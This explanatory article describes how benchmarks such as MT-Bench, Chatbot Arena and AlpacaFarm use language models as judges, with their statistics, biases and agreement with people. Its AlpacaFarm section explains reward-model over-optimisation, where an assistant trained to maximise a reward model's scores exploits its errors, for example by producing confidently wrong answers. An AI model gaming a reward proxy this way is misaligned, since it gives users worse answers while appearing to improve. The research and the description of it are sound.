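# Benchmarks that use language models as judges of AI assistants, and how their grading criteria are standardised

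## Why are AI assistants graded by other AI models?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that responds to requests in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Researchers compare assistants using benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. Since 2023, many benchmarks have used another language model to score the answers. This LLM judge receives a question and one or two answers, and returns a score or a judgement of which answer is better.

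Older benchmarks did not need a judge. MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge, consists of multiple-choice questions, and a short program checks the model's choices against an answer key. Such exact-match scoring takes little computation and requires no judgement, but it only works where a question has one right answer. Much of what people ask an assistant is open-ended, with many acceptable answers, some better than others. For example, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which has no answer key.

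Closed questions can also hide differences that a user would notice. Zheng and colleagues compared LLaMA-13B, which Meta had trained only to continue text, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after further training on conversations. In reply to a multiple-choice question, both correctly conveyed that the money supply rises when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds. When they were then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna explained the effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs.

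Researchers long scored machine translations and summaries by having someone write a good reference answer in advance and having a program count how many words the machine's answer shared with it. BLEU (Papineni et al., 2002) counts the words and short runs of words that a machine translation has in common with a professional one, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. ROUGE applies a similar count to summaries, and mainly measures how much of the reference text the summary recovers. But even correct translations of the same sentence differ in their choice and order of words, as Papineni et al. acknowledged, and good answers to an open-ended request can vary far more.

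Metrics that count shared words can score a false answer above a true one. Suppose the reference answer is "the meeting is on Tuesday". The answer "the meeting is not on Tuesday" is false but shares five of its six words with the reference, while "we will gather the day after Monday" is true but shares only one of its seven. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared such metrics with people's opinions of chatbot replies. They found a very weak correlation for Twitter conversations and no correlation for technical conversations about Ubuntu, a computer operating system.

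People can grade open-ended answers, and many of these benchmarks try to predict their preferences, but human grading is slow and expensive. Papineni and colleagues had already complained that human evaluations of translations could take months and that the labour couldn't be reused. Comparing chatbot answers is also slow. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) asked graduate students to compare pairs of answers and check the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per pair. At that rate, one person would need between 8 and 13 hours to make 160 comparisons between two models, and would have to start again if a developer then changed one of the models.

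### The first GPT-4 graders

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and within weeks two groups had tried it as a grader. One was LMSYS, a research organisation with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. Its blog post *Vicuna* (30 March 2023) introduced the chatbot of the same name. The team had GPT-4 write difficult questions and selected 80 of them in eight categories. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and another chatbot's answer into one prompt, and GPT-4 scored both out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and the post's title included the phrase "90%* ChatGPT Quality". The note for the asterisk described the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific". The team also found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of code and mathematics.

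The post's own figures justify the caution, because Vicuna's score depended partly on which other answer was in the prompt. Its total on the same 80 questions was 704 when the other answer came from Alpaca, a weaker chatbot from Stanford, and 638 when it came from ChatGPT. The 92% figure was therefore not a fixed measure of how good Vicuna was.

*G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), posted a day earlier, on 29 March, described a method for grading summaries and dialogue replies that gave the model much fuller instructions. The judge prompt is the written instructions a judge receives, together with the question and the answer or answers. The rubric is the part of the prompt that sets out what counts as a good answer, with any scale or points attached, and each item in it is a criterion. Vicuna's rubric amounted to four nouns, while the G-Eval prompt for summaries defined each criterion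 and covered one at a time. For coherence, it gave a scale from 1 to 5 and explained that a summary should be well organised and give a connected account of its topic.

From that definition GPT-4 wrote a list of steps for carrying out the evaluation, and the steps went into the prompt as well. There was one more refinement. Models tend to return the same whole number over and over, which produces many ties, so Liu and colleagues weighted each possible score by its probability:

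score = p(1) × 1 + p(2) × 2 + … + p(5) × 5

These probabilities were not available for GPT-4, so they were estimated by having it score each text 20 times. For example, twelve scores of 4 and eight of 3 give an average of 3.6.

They then tested the method on SummEval, a collection of summaries that people had already rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The average correlation between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings was 0.514, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The versions of ROUGE, which counts matching words, reached between 0.165 and 0.205, and UniEval, a smaller model built specifically for evaluation, reached 0.474. GPT-4 did better than both but was still far from reproducing the human ratings. Without the self-written steps, its correlation was only slightly lower, at 0.500.

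### Three ways to grade

By the summer of 2023, several groups had built benchmarks and tools that used LLMs as judges. AlpacaFarm used them in place of human annotators, AlpacaEval used them to rank models, PandaLM was a small model trained to judge, and MT-Bench used them to grade assistants in conversation. Zheng and colleagues, who made MT-Bench, reported that GPT-4 agreed with human graders in over 80% of cases, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That result did much to legitimise the practice, although the paper also documented several biases in the judges. It distinguished three modes of grading.

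In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. Choosing between two answers is easier than placing one on a scale, and the verdicts change less when a different model is the judge. But comparing every pair of models takes 45 sets of comparisons for ten models and 1,225 for fifty. Many benchmarks therefore compare each model only with a fixed baseline model, which takes just fifty sets for fifty models.

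In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. The number of judgements needed grows only in proportion to the number of models being graded. But two answers of slightly different quality may well get the same score, and scores are likely to shift if the judge model changes, so results from different judges are hard to compare.

Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt. The judge can use it to decide whether an answer is correct, whereas BLEU counts the words an answer shares with a reference. This matters most in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 could solve an elementary problem on its own yet still accept a wrong answer to it, because the answers in the prompt misled it. In a test of 10 questions, each graded with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with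 the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference solution.

These modes can be combined. A judge can receive a reference solution with either one answer or two, and the Vicuna team's method showed GPT-4 a pair of answers but had it score each one.

### Chatbot Arena and its ranking

To know whether a judge's preferences resemble people's, researchers need a record of what people prefer. Many have used Chatbot Arena, a public website that LMSYS opened in April 2023. A visitor types any request and sees two answers side by side, from models that the site chooses and does not name. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting buttons as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

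Chiang and colleagues gave voters no rubric because they considered it too difficult to hold so many different people to one consistent standard. They asked voters only to choose between two answers because this does not require a rubric. A vote records which answer somebody preferred, but not why. The voters are also not representative of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, and 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 were in English.

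Turning votes into a ranking takes some statistics, because models do not all meet each other equally often, and a model that has faced weak opponents will have won more than it deserves. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the probability that a voter prefers A is

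P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where e is the constant 2.718. Two models of equal strength each win half the time. If A is ahead by 1, it should win 73% of its meetings with B, and if it is ahead by 2, 88%. A computer searches for the set of strengths under which the recorded votes are most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, so one model's strength can stay fixed at zero. The estimates also connect models that have never met: if A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, then A should beat C 88% of the time. The price of a single number is that the model has no room for a circle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

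In its first months the site used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after every game. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023 because, according to Chiang and colleagues, that method gives better statistical estimates. Researchers at the University of Michigan (2025) tested several rating systems on held-back votes and found Bradley-Terry accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a rating system used in competitive video gaming, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven.

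The site later changed its name to LMArena, then to Arena in January 2026. It still uses votes to calculate a Bradley-Terry rating, and according to its *FAQ* it counts only votes on anonymous models. Arena now publishes each model's rank alongside the range of ranks consistent with the uncertainty in the scores. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own, and two models whose ranges overlap count as tied. Arena has separate leaderboards for web development, images, video, document work and agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps.

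Arena began as a student project but is now also a large business. When it changed its name, it put its audience at more than 5 million people a month. It sells evaluations to AI developers, among others, so some of the firms in its ranking are also its customers. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

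### Win rate, agreement, rank correlation and kappa

Benchmarks that use a baseline model usually report a win rate, the share of questions on which the judge prefers a model's answer to the baseline's. Ties commonly count as half a win, so a model with 50 wins, 10 ties and 40 losses has a win rate of 55%. Readers need to know the baseline to interpret a win rate, because 55% against a weak model may be a worse result than 45% against a strong one.

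Agreement describes the judge. It is the share of cases in which two graders, say an LLM judge and a person, reach the same verdict. Rank correlation describes the benchmark's final ordering of models and how closely it follows another ordering, such as Arena's. Spearman's version runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For n models without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

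If a benchmark ranks four models in the same order as Arena except for two swapped neighbours, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. Kendall's tau, a common alternative, is the share of model pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Here that is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

A high rank correlation does not require high agreement. A judge may be wrong about many individual answers, but if its mistakes affect all models equally, they largely cancel out over hundreds of questions. The ranking can then be right even though the judge's verdict on any one answer is unreliable.

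Raw agreement can flatter a judge, because two graders will sometimes coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each choose answer A in 80 of 100 cases, and they agree in 80 of the 100. If their choices were independent, both would pick A in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both would pick B in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which means their agreement is a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect. A judge that always picked A would also agree with this person in 80% of cases, but its kappa would be zero.

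Correcting for chance agreement makes a difference to Arena's own votes. Chiang and colleagues had two experts grade 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and the much weaker Llama-2-13B. The original voters agreed with one of the experts in 72.8% of cases, a rate the researchers consider high. But the voters favoured GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and that expert favoured it 89.4% of the time, and two graders choosing independently at those rates would agree in about 75% of cases. The two experts agreed with each other in 89.8% of cases, against roughly 79% by chance, for a kappa of about 0.5. These calculations ignore ties, and counting ties as a separate verdict would lower the chance figures and raise kappa. Even so, agreement in the seventies is weak evidence that the votes are reliable when one model wins such a large share of contests.

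## How does MT-Bench score a conversation?

MT-Bench consists of 80 short conversations, each with a question and a follow-up. Zheng and colleagues wrote ten for each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extracting information from a text, reasoning, mathematics, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, the 2023 post that launched the benchmark, says the team identified these categories by analysing what visitors to Chatbot Arena had asked in its first two months.

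The follow-ups depend on the first turn. After writing the travel blog post about Hawaii, for example, the assistant has to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. One mathematics question asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the follow-up asks for an x such that f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 0, an assistant that answered the first question correctly already has the solution to the second.

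### What the judge prompt contains

The benchmark's software supports both single-answer grading and pairwise comparison. The official instructions, reproduced in sinotec2's *LLM Judge*, recommend single-answer grading. The MT-Bench scores on the LMSYS leaderboard come from this mode, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The single-answer prompt opens with a request to act as an impartial judge and evaluate the quality of an assistant's answer. It then lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The list follows the words "such as", so the judge may consider other factors too. The prompt does not define or weight the six factors, so the judge must decide, for example, how much a mistake matters in a creative answer.

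The judge must write a short explanation before it gives a rating. A language model produces text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on what it has already written, so the explanation can affect the rating only if it comes first. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on training models from preferences, removed this step by adapting the MT-Bench prompt so that the judge returned only a number.

The rating is a number from 1 to 10, in a fixed format that a program can read. The prompt does not describe what a 4 or a 7 looks like.

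The pairwise prompt lists the same six factors but also tells the judge to choose the assistant that "follows the user's instructions and answers the user's question better". The judge answers A, B or tie. The prompt also warns the judge not to let the order of the answers, their length or the assistants' names affect the verdict. Judges still favoured answers because of their position, so the software runs each comparison twice, with the answers swapped the second time. The copy of the code on Hugging Face labels a result "inconsistent" if the two verdicts differ. The single-answer prompt has no warning about length, although depth and level of detail are easier to achieve in a long answer.

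MT-Bench has two rubrics. The shorter one is used for the 30 of 80 conversations that cover mathematics, reasoning and coding, and it lists only correctness and helpfulness as factors. For these conversations, the judge also receives a reference solution.

GPT-4 wrote the reference solutions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked the 40 for mathematics and reasoning and found that 15 were incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference solution gives the area as 0 and concludes that the points lie on a line, but the area is 3. A judge that relied on this reference would mark down an assistant for answering correctly.

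### How 160 grades become one score

The judge grades each conversation twice. The first prompt contains only the opening question and its answer. The second contains the whole conversation and an instruction to focus on the second answer.

Zheng and colleagues had also tried splitting the two turns into separate prompts, but GPT-4 then had trouble finding the earlier answer that a follow-up referred to. In one case, the user asked for five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, and then for a concrete plan for the second one. Assistant A wrote a plan for the second artwork on its list, Salvador Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*. GPT-4 mistakenly used Assistant B's list, where the second artwork was the *Mona Lisa*, and preferred B for answering the question. Putting the full conversations in one prompt greatly reduced this problem.

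The final score is the mean of all the grades:

MT-Bench score = (sum of the 160 grades) / 160

Every turn counts equally, so the score is the average of the first-turn and second-turn means. In 2023 GPT-4 averaged 8.96 on first turns and 9.03 on second turns, for an overall score of 8.99. That left little room for higher scores, and leading models now score above 9, according to *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026).

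Models with similar scores can have different strengths. The chatbots Vicuna-13B and WizardLM-13B scored 6.39 and 6.35, a difference of five or six points out of a possible 1,600. But WizardLM was better on first turns (7.12 against 6.81) and worse on follow-ups (5.59 against 5.96). LMSYS published these averages by turn and compared several models by category. It did not publish separate scores for accuracy or creativity, because the judge combines accuracy, relevance and creativity into a single number, which Zheng and colleagues list as a limitation. They also acknowledge that they concentrated on helpfulness and largely neglected safety, and suggest that a modified prompt could cover honesty and harmlessness.

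An experiment by Zheng and colleagues suggests that the score is sensitive to style. They trained LLaMA-7B, a model that could only continue text, on about 3,000 conversations with GPT-4. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Another version, trained on 77 times as much text, reached 47.1 on MMLU but only 6.00 on MT-Bench. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a small set of good conversations can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. Some of the improvement was surely real, since a model that answers questions is more useful than one that only continues text. But the model had learned from GPT-4's answers and GPT-4 was also the judge, so part of the increase may reflect the model's resemblance to GPT-4.

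### How often GPT-4 and people agreed

To test the judge, Zheng and colleagues collected answers to all 80 conversations from six models: LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, Vicuna-13B, Claude-v1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 itself. They recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Each person judged at least 20 conversations and voted after each turn. This produced about 3,000 votes, and LMSYS (2023) released a dataset of 3,300.

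The labellers' instructions were almost identical to GPT-4's pairwise prompt, including the six undefined factors. The study could therefore test whether people and GPT-4 reach the same verdicts from the same instructions, but not whether those instructions describe what users want. Unlike GPT-4's prompt, the labellers' instructions said to use the tie button sparingly. Labellers earned $20 for 20 conversations, which the researchers equate to about $35 an hour. At that rate, a labeller spent less than two minutes on each conversation, which included four answers to read.

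For first-turn answers, the results were as follows.

| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties and inconsistent verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (pairwise comparison) and a person | 85% of 859 votes | 66% of 1,343 votes |
| GPT-4 (single-answer grading) and a person | 85% of 739 votes | 60% of 1,280 votes |
| Two people | 81% of 479 votes | 63% of 721 votes |
| A person and the majority of people | 90% of 631 votes | 81% of 892 votes |

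The widely quoted claim that GPT-4 agrees with people in over 80% of cases rests on 859 of the 1,343 votes. The researchers left out the other 484 (36%), in which the person called a tie, GPT-4 called a tie, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. The percentages in the table imply that GPT-4 and the person agreed in only about a third of these excluded votes.

Leaving out ties is a reasonable way to test whether two graders who both have a preference prefer the same answer, but it removes many of the hard-to-separate cases that a benchmark also has to score. Whether ties are included matters even more for single-answer grading, which MT-Bench uses by default. To compare this mode with the human votes, the researchers converted pairs of scores into verdicts and treated equal scores as ties. Agreement was 85% without ties and 60% with them.

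Correcting for chance gives a similar result. Two graders picking at random among A, B and tie would agree a third of the time, so agreement of 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 newer judges on the MT-Bench votes and found kappas between 0.38 and 0.51, although raw agreement was between 79% and 85%. They attribute the whole gap to chance, but their raw figures leave out ties while their kappas evidently include them, so the ties must account for much of it. The highest raw agreement, from a model released in February 2026, was 85%, the same as GPT-4's in 2023. People agree with one another only 81% of the time, so the human votes probably now limit agreement more than the quality of the judge does.

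### Does GPT-4 match a human grader?

In the table, GPT-4 agrees with people slightly more often than they agree with one another. This does not make it a better grader than a person, because a judge that usually sides with the majority will look better than the average person. If three people vote A, A and B, for example, only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Zheng and colleagues point this out, and calculated how often a person agrees with the majority as an upper limit for GPT-4. GPT-4 was 5 percentage points below that limit when ties were excluded and 15 points below when they were included.

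GPT-4's small lead also depends on the measure and the turn. For second-turn answers with ties counted, two people agreed in 67% of cases, and GPT-4 and a person agreed in 66%. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) reanalysed the 761 comparisons with at least two human votes, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like kappa but can handle more than two graders. The version used treats votes for A and a tie as a smaller disagreement than votes for A and B. Alpha was 0.478 among people and 0.396 between GPT-4 and people.

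*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of software tasks, tested an apparent lead of this kind. On summaries that the human raters disagreed about, GPT-4-turbo seemed to match their pooled rating much better than they matched one another. But when one of the raters took the judge's place, that rater had a similarly large lead. The lead came from how the comparison was set up, so it was not evidence of better judgement.

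Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depends on which models are compared. Among non-tied votes, it rose from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs that were far apart. The study included many unequal pairs. Nine of the 15 possible pairs of its six models involved LLaMA-13B or Alpaca-13B, which scored 2.61 and 4.53 on MT-Bench, while the other four scored between 6.39 and 8.99. The overall figure of 85% is an average over this mix. The 70% figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know whether a new model is slightly better than the last one, and guessing would achieve 50%.

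### When people saw GPT-4's verdict

Zheng and colleagues also studied disagreements between human labellers and GPT-4. The labeller saw GPT-4's explanation and could call it reasonable and keep the original vote, call it reasonable and change the vote, or call it wrong. In one example, the user asked for headlines about bio-energy that handled its ethical dilemmas carefully. GPT-4 chose Assistant A because none of Assistant B's headlines dealt with the ethics, an omission a hurried reader could easily miss.

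When people disagreed with GPT-4, they called its verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. In the other 41%, they found GPT-4's verdict reasonable but kept their vote, so a good part of the disagreement seems to come from questions with more than one defensible verdict. In some of the 34%, people had probably noticed a real mistake in their own vote.

These figures cannot show how often GPT-4 was right. Labellers saw its explanation only when it disagreed with them, so the study did not test whether they would also have abandoned a vote that GPT-4 shared. The study also did not compare GPT-4's explanations with another person's objections or with equally fluent arguments for the wrong answer, so there is no way to tell which labellers GPT-4 corrected and which it only persuaded.

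## How does AlpacaFarm simulate human annotators?

MT-Bench uses an LLM judge to grade finished assistants. AlpacaFarm, released in May 2023 by a team mostly from Stanford University, also uses LLM judges during training, in place of the people whose preferences assistants learn from.

Training an assistant on human preferences usually takes three steps. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. The model then writes two answers to each of several thousand instructions, and human annotators pick the better one. Finally, the developers use these choices, or labels, to train the model to write answers that people would prefer. There are many methods for the last step, but testing one takes thousands of human labels, and then hundreds more to check whether the new model is better. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a sandbox in which LLM judges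 supply both sets of labels. Researchers can try several methods there and pay for human labels only for the most promising one.

AlpacaFarm is a sandbox for comparing methods, so the methods that do best with its simulated labels only have to be the same ones that do best with human labels. The simulated labels do not have to produce a good assistant.

Every method started from the same model, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that the team had trained on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the annotators chose the better answer in each pair. Most of the methods then used these choices to train a reward model, which scores the quality of any answer. Training the reward model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula as Chatbot Arena's ranking, but with a score for each answer instead of a strength for each model.

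The three most successful methods used the reward model in different ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to each request and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the assistant. Expert iteration does the same for a new set of instructions and then trains the assistant on the highest-scoring answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, repeatedly adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

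### The pool of 13 annotators

The obvious way to simulate human annotators is to use GPT-4 with a single prompt. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, but it was much more consistent. Dubois and colleagues found that a single human verdict differed from the majority of three other human verdicts 35% of the time, compared with 10% when all four verdicts came from GPT-4.

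AlpacaFarm uses a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts explain what makes a good response, but differ in the number of worked examples and the format of the reply. Some ask for verdicts on several pairs of responses at once. The models also sample their replies with some randomness, so the same annotator can give different verdicts on the same pair.

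One GPT-4 annotator is instructed to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. Dubois and colleagues list this among the ways they tried to match the variety of human annotators. Because the two instructions are opposite, they should add disagreement about length without greatly changing the pool's overall preference. The pool chose the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for people. When only one answer contained a list, the pool chose that answer 63% of the time, compared with 69% for people.

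Changing the prompt had less effect than changing the model. Annotators that used the same model tended to agree with one another, so most of the pool's variety came from mixing GPT-4 with two weaker models. ChatGPT sometimes replied that neither answer was better, although its prompt told it to choose, and the team had to lower the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both". The software put each pair in random order because the simulated annotators often favoured the first answer.

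In a short guideline, the team told the human annotators to consider whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically, but ultimately to follow their own preference. Annotators could mark a response as only slightly better, which they did in about 18% of cases, but they could not choose a tie. The team counted slight preferences as full ones.

### Flipping a quarter of the labels

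People also contradict themselves. To imitate this, AlpacaFarm reverses 25% of the pool's verdicts at random when it produces training labels. Before flipping, the pool agrees with the majority of human annotators 65% of the time. A flipped label matches that majority only if the original verdict did not, so agreement falls to

0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.575, or 57.5%

Random guessing would achieve 50%. The software produces the flips by replacing half of all labels with coin tosses, so the team pays for only the other half. Half of the coin tosses match the verdict the pool would have given, which leaves a quarter of all labels flipped.

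AlpacaFarm does not flip labels when it evaluates models, because uniform noise would leave their order unchanged. A model with a true win rate of w would end up with

0.75 × w + 0.25 × (1 − w) = 0.25 + 0.5 × w

so win rates of 60% and 50% would become 55% and 50%. The better model would still be ahead, but the gap would be half as large and harder to detect with a limited number of questions.

### Why did the researchers want noise?

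A reward model only estimates what people like, so optimising too hard for its scores will exploit its errors. If it overrates confident answers, for example, picking the highest-scoring of four answers will do little harm, but picking the highest-scoring of 1,024 may select one that is confidently wrong. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for the point where the reward score keeps rising but people start to like the answers less.

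With human labels, Dubois and colleagues found that the win rate rose and then fell as they ran PPO for longer or drew more samples. PPO did best after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps in a full run. The noisy pool of simulated annotators reproduced this rise and fall. With a single consistent GPT-4 annotator, the win rate kept rising and best-of-1024 was far ahead of PPO, whereas PPO was ahead with human labels. Anyone relying on the GPT-4 simulator would therefore have picked the wrong method and trained for too long.

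The team then tested whether label noise or annotator variety caused the over-optimisation, using best-of-n sampling with up to 1,024 samples. Without flipped labels, neither the single GPT-4 annotator nor the pool of 13 annotators produced over-optimisation. GPT-4 with 25% of its labels flipped seemed to produce some, and the pool with flipped labels produced the most. The noise therefore mattered much more than the variety of annotators.

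The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest of these rates that caused over-optimisation. The simulator's success in reproducing that effect is therefore less impressive than it first appears. The flips also made the simulated labels less consistent than human ones. A single verdict differed from the majority in 43% of cases, compared with 35% for people and 26% for the simulated pool without flips.

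Over-optimisation can also occur without label noise, as it did in earlier experiments where a large reward model stood in for people and much smaller reward models learned from its preferences. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) built on those experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using AlpacaFarm's instructions and adding 25% noise to some of their labels. They trained five small reward models and counted an answer as good only if all five scored it highly. In best-of-n sampling, this and similar rules improved the final result by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

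Researchers still use AlpacaFarm in this way. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied what happens when developers collect new labels and retrain the reward model over four rounds. Over-optimisation shrank but did not disappear. Both studies took their labels from a reward model that Dubois and colleagues had trained on the human data, rather than from the 13 simulated annotators. That model is free to run and always gives the same verdict on the same responses.

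Random flips also differ from human disagreement because they are as likely to reverse an obvious verdict as a close one. When one answer is good and the other is nonsense, the simulator will still prefer the nonsense a quarter of the time. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several analyses in which most disagreement had systematic causes, such as ambiguous wording, and only a minority came from carelessness.

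A better simulator might predict which questions people will disagree about. Ni and colleagues tested whether models can do this by asking them what share of annotators would choose each label in tasks on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers. On the items that divided people most, models trained to reason through problems with a single correct answer usually did worse than comparable models without that training. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, concludes that language models still have limited ability to simulate it and that their judgements cover a narrower range of views than people's do. The problem that the flips were meant to solve therefore remains in newer judges.

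### The 805 evaluation instructions

AlpacaFarm evaluates a model by using the simulated annotators to calculate its win rate against Davinci003 on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues chose Davinci003 as the baseline because it was about as good as the models they were training and researchers knew it well.

The instructions come from five existing test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the 80 questions written for Vicuna. They include requests to discuss the causes of the Great Depression, suggest toys for imaginative play, and turn Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech into a rap song. None of the requests has a follow-up, and most are fairly simple.

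The team wanted this mixture to resemble what people really ask. Stanford had put its Alpaca chatbot online for a week in March 2023, and Dubois and colleagues report that it received about 300,000 queries. The terms of use did not allow them to publish these, so they selected 200 by hand for a private comparison, leaving out personal information, unsafe requests and questions about the chatbot itself. They then calculated the win rates of 11 systems on both the mixture and the 200 queries. The win rates on one set accounted for 97% of the variation in those on the other (an r-squared of 0.97).

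This supports the choice of instructions, but the test was not very demanding. The systems ranged from a bare LLaMA-7B, with a win rate of 11%, to GPT-4, with 79%, and almost any reasonable set of instructions would separate those two. The order of the systems matched less closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in the published version. The simulated annotators graded the responses to both sets of instructions, so the comparison cannot show whether people would have agreed with their verdicts.

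### How well did the simulator match people?

On individual answers, the pool agreed with the majority of three human annotators 65% of the time, and a fourth person agreed with that majority 66% of the time. One GPT-4 prompt reached 68%, but the team preferred the pool for its variety. These figures are well below the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench, partly because the MT-Bench figure leaves out ties, while AlpacaFarm's annotators had to choose even when two answers differed only in punctuation.

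According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, the same team's later benchmark, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the human majority 62.2% of the time. The pool does only about three percentage points better than this rule, which ignores the answers' content. The difference is much larger in ranking models. Over nine models, the length rule's ranking had a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for AlpacaFarm's single GPT-4 annotator.

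The human annotators were crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates, the team kept the 16 who agreed with the researchers' verdicts more than 70% of the time on a test. The team later dropped one who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, the rate random clicking would produce. That was a good reason to drop this person, but using GPT-4 to screen the people who are testing it tilts the comparison slightly in its favour.

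In the main test, the team trained each whole method on simulated labels and evaluated it with simulated annotators, then trained it on human labels and evaluated it with people. The table shows win rates against Davinci003. Rows marked with an asterisk are existing models that the team did not train, so only the evaluation differs for these models.

| Model or method | Simulated | Human |
|---|---|---|
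| GPT-4* | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT* | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| LLaMA-7B trained on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Starting model (10,000 examples) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further training on preferred answers only | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001* | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-7B* | 11.3% | 6.5% |

The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.98. Excluding the four existing models lowers it to 0.94, which is the fairer figure for a tool that compares training methods. The lower figure is based on only six rows, with one neighbouring pair in the wrong order.

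That pair is the starting model and the version trained on 52,000 examples. The starting model's win rate was 3.6 points higher than the other's when people judged and 2.5 points lower when the simulator did. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so neither gap is large.

The other mismatch is between ChatGPT and PPO. People put PPO ahead by 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, but the simulator put ChatGPT ahead by 14.6. Dubois and colleagues do not consider the simulator's ranking a major mistake, because they would not expect a small LLaMA model to be much better than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and they suspect this lost it votes. Its answers averaged 333 characters, while those of the PPO model trained on human labels averaged 683 after 40 steps. Here the researchers trust the simulator's ranking more than the human one, although they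 are using the human ranking to validate the simulator.

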